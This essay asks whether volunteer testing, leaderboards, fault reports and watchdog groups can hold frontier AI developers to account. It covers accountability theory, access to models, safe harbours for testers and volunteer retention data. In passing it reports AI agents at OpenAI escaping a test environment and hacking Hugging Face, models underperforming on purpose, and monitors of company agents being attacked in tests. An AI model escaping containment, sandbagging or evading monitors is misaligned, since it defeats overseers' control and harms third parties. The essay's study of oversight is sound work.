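# Can distributed public participation provide a meaningful check on frontier AI developers?

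## What a public check on an AI developer has to achieve

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. People outside these companies and government also examine the models. They try to make them misbehave, vote on which answers are better, report faults, and compare what a company does with what it promised. Some earn money or prizes, but many are unpaid. Several overlapping terms are used in this area. Crowd evaluation means testing or rating AI systems with many outside participants, paid or unpaid. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to expose its weaknesses. Citizen science, an older practice, is research in which members of the public collect, classify or analyse data, for example on bird numbers or air quality.

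A public check is work by people outside the company and the state that makes a developer explain, change or stop something when it otherwise would not have. Public testing can be useful without being a check in this sense. For example, a company may train its next model on data from ten thousand testers and still release that model on the date it had already planned.

### What developers decide

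California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of September 2025 lists the decisions an outsider might want to check. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also publish a shorter report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks it sees in using its models internally. The law requires the company to describe its choices but leaves most of them to the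 company.

Those choices begin with whether to start a training run and what abilities to aim for. The company then decides how far its own staff may rely on a model that nobody outside has seen, for instance to write the code for its successor. Next it decides when to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring of users. Finally, it decides how much to disclose. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

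The public can see some of a developer's activities far better than others. Anyone with an account can test a released model and its safeguards, and anyone can read a published framework. But training and internal use happen inside the company, and a volunteer who objected to either would normally learn of it too late.

California's SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi et al. (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover that year's OpenAI hacking incident. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts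 as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Accountability

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good in government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The relationship has three parts. First, the actor must inform the forum about its conduct, which includes explaining and justifying it. Second, the forum can question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. Third, the forum can pass judgement, after which it must be possible for the actor to face consequences, even if none follow.

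Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition also applies to AI companies, and much of what they offer doesn't meet it. Transparency alone is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what a developer discloses, such as a long safety report posted on its website. Consultation also fails, because it gathers views before a decision and doesn't oblige anyone to justify the decision afterwards. Bovens considered it an empirical question whether citizens' panels and interest groups provide full accountability, because they often lack any means to judge or to sanction.

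Two features of the definition make it easier for volunteers to meet. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that wrecks a career, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, can usually only expose a failing and suggest a remedy, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. So a group with no powers could still help hold a developer to account, provided that somebody with powers backs it.

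Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI but is stricter about consequences: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Makers of WiFi equipment submit to compatibility tests because customers would not buy devices that fail them, and cars have to pass inspection because the law requires it. Kun thinks neither the market nor the law yet puts enough pressure on AI products to make them reliably accountable. If a volunteer group's findings brought a developer a week of bad press, that might count as a consequence on Bovens's wording, but it probably would not on Kun's unless the bad press led to something. Kun sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability, and so adds a step after the sanction, an update to the AI system.

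### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists distinguish between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, two ways an overseer can find out what it needs to know. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) used the terms to defend the US Congress against the charge that it neglected to supervise federal agencies, and *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) quotes its definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities "at its own initiative" to find and deter violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" that lets citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

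Alarms require little work from the overseer, because people who already have a reason to watch do the watching. An agency may also behave better if it expects someone to raise an alarm. Volunteers who test AI models or read safety frameworks act as alarms in this sense.

The definition of a check also includes a remedy. In the original fire-alarm metaphor, Congress puts alarm boxes on street corners, but it also builds fire houses and sometimes sends out an engine of its own. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew a lot about the procedures that keep agencies in line and far less about when individual legislators step in. Congress has authority over agencies because it funds them and can rewrite their powers. No public body has similar authority over a private AI company unless a law grants it.

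SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. The office "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" the public's, so it could leave every public report unread without breaching that clause. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to see what others have reported. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from LawAI, says it is unclear what consequences will follow even from reports by companies and insiders.

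*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations for baseline state standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law. Most of them concern routine monitoring, but a state with those powers could also act on warnings from the public.

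OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and funding a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. It is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that no equivalent agency oversees the AI body.

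### Forms of participation and the test of a changed decision

Public participation takes five main forms. In a test competition, entrants try to make a model fail under set rules, for prizes or standing. On a voting leaderboard, users compare answers from different models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. In fault reporting, people who run into a problem, often in ordinary use, report it to the developer, a public database or an authority. Watchdog groups compare a company's conduct with the commitments in its published framework. Their findings can matter legally in California, where SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework. Consultations ask people what rules or behaviour they would like to see.

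The same test applies to all five. A check is meaningful if it changed a decision. The decision may be a developer's, such as postponing a release, strengthening a safeguard or disclosing something it had meant to withhold, or a government's, such as opening an investigation or writing a new rule. Counting the participants or the faults they find is not enough to show that a decision changed. For example, if volunteers report a fault that the company's staff had already found and scheduled for repair, their report did not cause the repair, even if it happens within a week.

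Outsiders can rarely see that schedule, so attribution will often be a matter of judgement. The yardstick also misses deterrence. Bovens points out that many actors foresee a forum's bad verdict and adjust beforehand. A developer that fixes a weakness because it expects the public to find it has changed a decision, but outsiders can't see the public's influence. Some undercounting therefore seems unavoidable. Crediting invisible influence would be worse, because organisers like to claim influence, companies like to look responsive, and nobody could contradict either. Changed decisions also differ in size, and blocking one troublesome prompt is hardly comparable to delaying a model.

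### Five conditions

A public effort needs five things to change a decision. It needs access to the system or the facts in question. Outsiders often have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It needs sustained participation, because developers keep replacing their models and last year's test may describe a product that no longer exists. Its findings have to be reliable. They also need uptake, meaning that a developer, regulator, court or legislature uses them in a decision. Finally, the effort has to stay independent of the company it watches.

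Strength in four of these conditions does not make up for the lack of the fifth. As a rough illustration, if each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. In reality, the conditions affect one another. For example, testers have a reason to be lenient with a company that can withdraw their access.

People may ignore a warning if its source is unreliable or may not be independent. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews what goes wrong with people who raise alarms. Some are biased in what they report. Students, for example, complain to the professor about a teaching assistant's low grades but never about undeserved high ones. Others raise alarms too often. In a model of the US courts, a dissenting judge with extreme views signals trouble so often that the Supreme Court starts to ignore the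 signals. In elections, a challenger's accusations can be highly informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls them fake and voters disregard them.

If a volunteer finds a prompt that reliably draws dangerous instructions out of a released AI model, a regulator can verify the finding by running the prompt. The regulator can't test a claim that an unreleased model misbehaved inside the company this way, and has to take someone's word for it. Poor access therefore also damages reliability and uptake, even when the claim is true.

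Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not automatically credible. Commenting on a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, Bawn lists what can make a source believable: it takes an action that requires real effort or expense, it would be penalised for lying, or its interests are seen to match the listener's. A loose crowd of volunteers is at a disadvantage because it usually lacks the reputation that an established organisation has at stake, and it has to spend effort just to understand the issue. Bawn also argues that legislators usually know the preferences of the groups they hear from. If so, open bias does limited harm because the listener can discount it, and a watchdog that quietly takes a developer's money is more dangerous than one that publicly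 campaigns against the company.

### Two starting positions

One common view is that lay users see what experts miss. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) note that AI systems adapt to several layers of social context that shape their outcomes. They advise researchers to involve people with lived experience in designing evaluations, collecting data and interpreting results. A person who has claimed disability benefits may well spot damaging advice that an engineer would approve because it is fluent and polite. This view is often accompanied by a democratic argument. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 86 per cent would support independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and complains that a handful of executives and officials are deciding these matters in private. In the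 1920s, the philosopher John Dewey similarly argued that most citizens need not be able to carry out the investigations, so long as they can judge what the results mean for their common concerns.

The opposite view is that only insiders, states or well-funded experts can constrain AI developers. Insiders know about training and internal use, states can compel companies to act, and funded experts have time and a reputation that a crowd lacks. Kun describes obstacles that support this view. Powerful organisations may refuse to answer, and the workings of many systems are opaque even to professionals. The journalist Walter Lippmann, Dewey's opponent, doubted that citizens could ever be well enough informed. He held that public pressure gets results only when it strengthens officials who are already enforcing a rule or sponsoring a new one.

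Much of this is compatible, since the case for lay users is mostly about noticing problems, while the case for insiders, states and experts is mostly about forcing a company to act on them. The two sides disagree about whether noticing a problem is ever enough to make a company act. If a developer changes a release because of volunteers' findings, and no regulator, court or major customer was pressing for the same change, someone who sides with Lippmann ought to reconsider. Someone who sides with Dewey ought to worry if every well-documented case turns out to have involved such pressure.

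## Getting access to the systems and facts to be checked

A volunteer can only notice what the developer lets outsiders see. Most people see only a chat window. Some outsiders get more access through a paid API, downloadable models, or early access under contract. A few specialists under contract have had the most access, working in a company's offices and studying what its unreleased models did.

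### From the chat window to the company's own records

A saved chatbot conversation is evidence that the product gave that answer to that account on that day, but it doesn't show why. The company usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user never sees, and may also filter answers or send some requests to a different model.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They could do this only because six online collections held prompts that someone had leaked or published. In 34 of the products, they found at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt instructed the model to use the user's personal information without ever mentioning it, so the user would have seen only a well-informed answer. To check whether the prompts were genuine, they questioned the collections' maintainers and compared copies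 of the same prompt across collections. These checks are weaker evidence than confirmation from the company, because a single fake could spread to several collections.

An API, an interface for programs, lets a tester's own software send thousands of questions to a specific version of a model. Testers can then measure how often the model refuses, or how often its answer changes when they change only an applicant's name in the question. The results may not hold for the chat product, which has its own system prompt and filters.

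Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then keep a copy that never changes, examine its internal activity, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their flagship models, and weights don't show what the company knew when it trained the model.

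Lack of hardware also limits what outsiders can check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company retrained its downloadable gpt-oss models to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Few outsiders could have afforded the hardware to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, and changed the retraining process after their comments.

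Early access lets an assessor test what a model can do before the public has it. OpenAI has given some assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the text of the model's reasoning, which can reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose. In return, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, even an unreleased model's outputs count as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends on the result. The company may keep changing the model after the test, so a finding about an early version may not apply to the released one.

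Some claims are about a company's internal operations, such as whether its monitoring catches its own AI agents when they misbehave, or how much AI speeds up its research. Checking these claims takes internal models, logs and training records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, work with their most capable internal models. METR's *Updates* page also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor the company's own agents. Both times, the testers found new weaknesses that nobody could have found by prompting a public chatbot.

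### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors to test whether more access is always better. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

The first audit measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

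gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Across 1,650 small models, a larger probe cut the average error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is in the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them already has the evidence.

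The second audit aimed to detect a developer who cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

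The third audit looked for lies by four language models with downloadable weights, using the same scoring. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 without any internal layer and 0.98 with one. With one layer, 100 transcripts were enough to score 0.92. But even with full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 only on the kind of lie they had trained on, and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds.

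A public project usually has many people and few privileges, so it should look for questions like the one about fairness, where volunteers can make up for poor access by collecting more answers. It can't do the same about cheating. If a developer gave known auditors better answers than it gave everyone else, an outside group that saw only those answers would have no way to tell. Volunteers do have one advantage here, which is that their accounts look like those of ordinary customers and are harder to single out. (Models that recognise tests are a separate problem.)

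These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to frontier models. The first two audits used toy models with five input features, and even the largest probe had only about 200,000 parameters. The probe's size also doesn't affect the cost of running the model under test, which volunteer groups often can't afford.

### What keeps outsiders out

AI companies commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, and red teaming consists largely of trying to do so. A tester who succeeds may lose their account. For example, the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

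Identity checks are another obstacle. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. This makes it harder for criminals to hide, but it also lets the company see who is testing its models and shuts out people who can't or won't hand over an ID.

Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is expensive. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a hypothetical but plausible $20 a run, it would cost $6,000 to look for that fault in one version of one model. For comparison, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

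Sometimes the public can't use the model at all. Because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. In June, Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A volunteer who asks Fable 5 about hacking may therefore be testing the weaker model instead.

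Developers keep other models internal. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an internal-only "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than the best model the company had released by mid-July. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. If so, volunteers can't reach the models that most need checking, and better terms of use would not give them access.

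### What privileged reviewers see

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about the redactions, but it doesn't make up for the limits on what the researchers could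 ask.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would instead see the unpublished material and publish reasoned conclusions.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), one of METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic, was done under an older arrangement, and the reviewers read only the internal version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".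 Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A volunteer who read the published report carefully would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Redaction mattered more in METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the reviewers had far more access. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important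 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted most of that detail from its summary of the estimate, including the limit to well-specified tasks. It described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on this point (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In public, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence wasn't false, but a reader would not have guessed how close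 the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even legislators have not seen the full evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee covering business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, but the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

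Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the race that people are worried about. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this kind of auditing. An auditor normally checks a standardised claim by a settled method, and neither exists here yet. If only a few people see the evidence, everyone else has to rely on their judgement, and other researchers can't help work out what the standards should be. Byrne's request offers a partial solution, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. It would do little to solve Cotra's problem, though, since members of parliament are not going to develop the missing methods.

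OpenAI is following more cautiously. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### How Facebook stopped two volunteer projects

Companies have shut down public monitoring before. In 2020, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and information about why Facebook had shown them. By October more than 6,500 people had joined, and Facebook demanded that the project stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive. Facebook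 said an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, required it to protect users' privacy. A senior official at the commission publicly replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, abandoned a study of Instagram, which Facebook owns, that same summer. About 1,500 volunteers had installed an add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. AlgorithmWatch concluded from these records that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin, which Facebook disputed. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that it was breaching the terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action that it could not afford to fight, and ended the project in July. Facebook denied making such a threat.

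Both projects had willing volunteers and a working method, and the company ended them without needing to win in court. AI red teamers are more exposed in one respect, because they deliberately produce behaviour that the terms forbid, whereas the Facebook volunteers recorded what appeared on their own screens anyway.

### Safe harbours and legal rights

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from account bans and legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed two kinds. The legal kind is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws. The technical kind protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them and by giving anyone the company bans a proper appeal. Testers need both, since a promise not to sue doesn't restore an account. More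 than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Progress has been uneven. After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of that protection unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which binds only the companies that adopt it.

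The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes furthest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable marketed models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided that the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure. Signatories may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which is much better than requiring their approval to publish. But signing is voluntary, each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the promise doesn't cover models kept in-house.

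The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data from these services to study systemic risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A looser provision covers publicly accessible data and is open to researchers at nonprofit associations, so an organised volunteer group might qualify. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

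The act has limited reach over AI because it covers services, not models. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation, so designation could extend the researchers' right to that service. The right would still not cover a training run or an unreleased model, because neither has public users.

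### Which access to seek first

A new public project should probably start with released products, using ordinary accounts and the API. Many of these tests need no special permission, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. Testers should record the exact input, the date, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts, including those in which nothing happened. Before trying to break safeguards, they should get a safe harbour in writing or work through an organisation that has one.

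Access to internal records is a poor first goal for volunteers, since companies grant it only to a few specialists on strict terms. Volunteers can still press for better terms for those specialists. Two modest demands are that every reviewer be allowed to disclose whether redactions affected the conclusions, as METR was, and that public authorities be able to read the unredacted version in confidence.

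A group with poor access should word its findings to match what it could observe. A chat user can support the claim that "the chat app gave dangerous instructions in 12 of 200 attempts on 3 December", but not that "the company trained the model carelessly", because the cause might be a filter, a system prompt or a switch to a weaker model. The group should word negative results even more carefully. If 500 attempts with one type of prompt produce no dangerous answer, the true rate for that type is probably below about 0.6%, assuming the attempts are independent and the product hasn't changed in the meantime. That limit doesn't apply to other types of prompt or to the model the company uses internally.

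## Recruiting participants and keeping them

A project that tests released products through ordinary accounts needs many participants, and it needs some of them to return each time a developer replaces a model. Attracting volunteers is usually much easier than keeping them. The best evidence comes from citizen science, which has more than twenty years of online records.

### How many people stay

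The largest count is by Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying online citizen science*, who gathered data on 14 million accounts at 16 projects between 1999 and June 2021. Volunteers in these projects lend computing power, analyse material such as photographs of galaxies, or record the wildlife they see. About 759,000 of them, or 5.4%, contributed anything in June 2021. The share varied enormously between projects:

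| Project | What volunteers do | Past contributors | Active in June 2021 | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EteRNA | Solve RNA-folding puzzles | 251,306 | 614 | 0.2% |
| Foldit | Solve protein-folding puzzles | 119,183 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Zooniverse | Classify images, transcribe texts | 2,326,955 | 20,748 | 0.9% |
| BOINC, including SETI@home | Lend computing power | 6,396,956 | 71,188 | 1.1% |
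| iNaturalist | Record plants and animals | 4,118,955 | 323,476 | 7.9% |
| eBird | Record birds | 695,511 | 341,990 | 49.2% |

Sign-up figures overstate participation even more than these totals do. Foldit had 533,000 accounts, but only 22% of their owners had ever completed a puzzle. Across the platforms, fewer than half of the people who contributed at least once were still active a year later.

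Community Notes, on the social network X, is closer to a public check. Volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and X shows a correction to everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found that retention was getting worse. Of the volunteers who contributed notes in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing them a year later, compared with 31% of those who joined in the second half of 2024. The programme kept going because it recruited people faster than it lost them, partly by opening to new countries, but it now has no countries left to add.

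### A few people do most of the work

Researchers often use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unevenly volunteers share the work. They rank contributors from least to most active and plot the running share of the work against the running share of people. If everyone did the same amount, the plot would be a straight diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the actual curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person in a large crowd does everything.

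On Galaxy Zoo, a Zooniverse project, the most active tenth of volunteers did 79% of the work over 30 days in 2019, while the least active half did 2.7%. Strasser and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.84. If work had been divided equally within the top tenth and within the rest, the coefficient would have been only 0.69 (0.79 minus 0.10), so contributions must also have varied widely inside those groups. iNaturalist was slightly more equal, at 0.76.

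In smaller projects, a few participants also contribute a disproportionate share of the work. According to *Who will stay?* (2022), 20 of the 6,488 participants in one Zooniverse project made 19% of the annotations. Boakes, Gliozzo and colleagues found in *Patterns of contribution to citizen science biodiversity projects* (2016) that four people had supplied more than a tenth of the 1.1 million records in a London wildlife archive, while about 35% of its recorders had submitted only one.

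An employer's encouragement doesn't seem to change this much. Allf and Larson (2025), in *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation*, followed 13,425 employees of a large American company who did citizen science through its volunteering programme. The employees gave 31,143 hours in almost three years, but the median volunteer gave one hour, 62% contributed only once, and the busiest fifth supplied 64% of the hours.

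### What AI projects have published

No public AI evaluation project appears to have published a retention rate, meaning the share of a group of newcomers who are still contributing after a set time. The closest evidence is from Chatbot Arena, a voting leaderboard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes its votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Only 6% of voter identifiers appeared over a month or more, but they accounted for 29% of the votes. The top 1% of identifiers accounted for 22%.

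These figures don't reliably measure retention. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several, and people in an office may share one. 92% of the votes date from 2024, so many voters had little time to return before the log ended. Another voting site, for AI-generated 3D objects, seems to depend less on a few enthusiasts. *3D Arena* (2025) reports that the median user cast 8 votes and that 3.7% of users cast more than 50.

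Two volunteer projects that produced training data for AI models are also informative, because the work resembles evaluation. Aya, a year-long effort to write and correct examples in many languages, registered 2,997 people. They were active on five days on average, and only a small fraction took part all year (*Aya Dataset* (2024) gives no exact share). Zooniverse volunteers surveyed in *Science Learning via Participation in Online Citizen Science* (2016) averaged a similar 4.6 active days, but the least engaged volunteers rarely responded, so the true Zooniverse average is probably lower. The other project, OpenAssistant, drew more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that a small number of them contributed a significant share of the data.

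AI projects probably lose participants about as fast as citizen science projects do. Nobody can be confident of this until the AI projects publish retention figures by joining date, which they already have the data to do.

### How many people to recruit

Suppose a project wants 500 active testers in a month. At Zooniverse's ratio of active to past contributors, 0.9%, it would need about 55,600 past contributors. At eBird's ratio, it would need about 1,000. If the 500 testers ran 10,000 tests that month and shared the work as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did, the 50 most active would run 7,900 tests, or 158 each, and the 250 least active would run 270 in total. If ten of those 50 left, the project would lose about 16% of its output.

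The first two numbers show how wide the range is, but they are poor recruitment targets, because the ratios also reflect a platform's age. People who left long ago stay in the total forever. A coordinator can plan better with a simple formula:

active people per month = new recruits per month × average number of active months per recruit

If recruits stay active for two months on average, 250 recruits a month will sustain 500 active testers. The share of all contributors to date who are active will fall from 17% after one year (500 of 3,000) to 1.7% after ten years (500 of 30,000), even though people stay just as long as before.

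Age can't explain the whole gap between Zooniverse and eBird, since eBird is older. eBird was still growing fast in 2021, which raises its ratio, and June is one of the busiest months for recording nature. But birdwatchers were also keeping lists long before eBird existed.

### Who takes part

Volunteers are rarely representative of the public. Strasser and colleagues estimated gender mainly from usernames and found that men made up over 90% of SETI@home's participants and 68% of Galaxy Zoo's, but only 51% of eBird's. In the computing projects, over 60% of the people who mentioned an occupation worked in science or IT, and another 20% had studied one of them. On Foldit, 90% had a background in science or IT. These figures on occupation and background are less reliable, because only 2% of the computing projects' users had filled in a profile, and only about a third of those profiles mentioned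 a job.

The AI projects look similar. About 68% of Aya's registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Most of the 270 people who answered OpenAssistant's survey were also men. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that 77% of the platform's conversations up to January 2024 were in English.

How much this matters depends on what a group claims. A fault in a model is real whoever finds it, but a crowd of programmers will mostly look for the faults that programmers think of, which weakens the argument that lay users notice what experts miss. Such a group also can't credibly say that "the public" accepts or rejects a model's behaviour, particularly when a tenth of its members cast most of the votes. It should publish who did the work as well as who signed up.

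Recruiting through existing organisations somewhat widens participation. Of the corporate volunteers who answered Allf and Larson's survey, 85% were new to citizen science. White people made up 60% of those who went on to take part, close to the American average of 58% and far below the 88% among typical volunteers on the same website. But 62% worked in science or technology, compared with 7% of the population. The makeup of the company's workforce presumably explains much of that. A project that recruited through libraries, churches or advice centres for benefit claimants might get a different mix.

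### What brings people in and what keeps them

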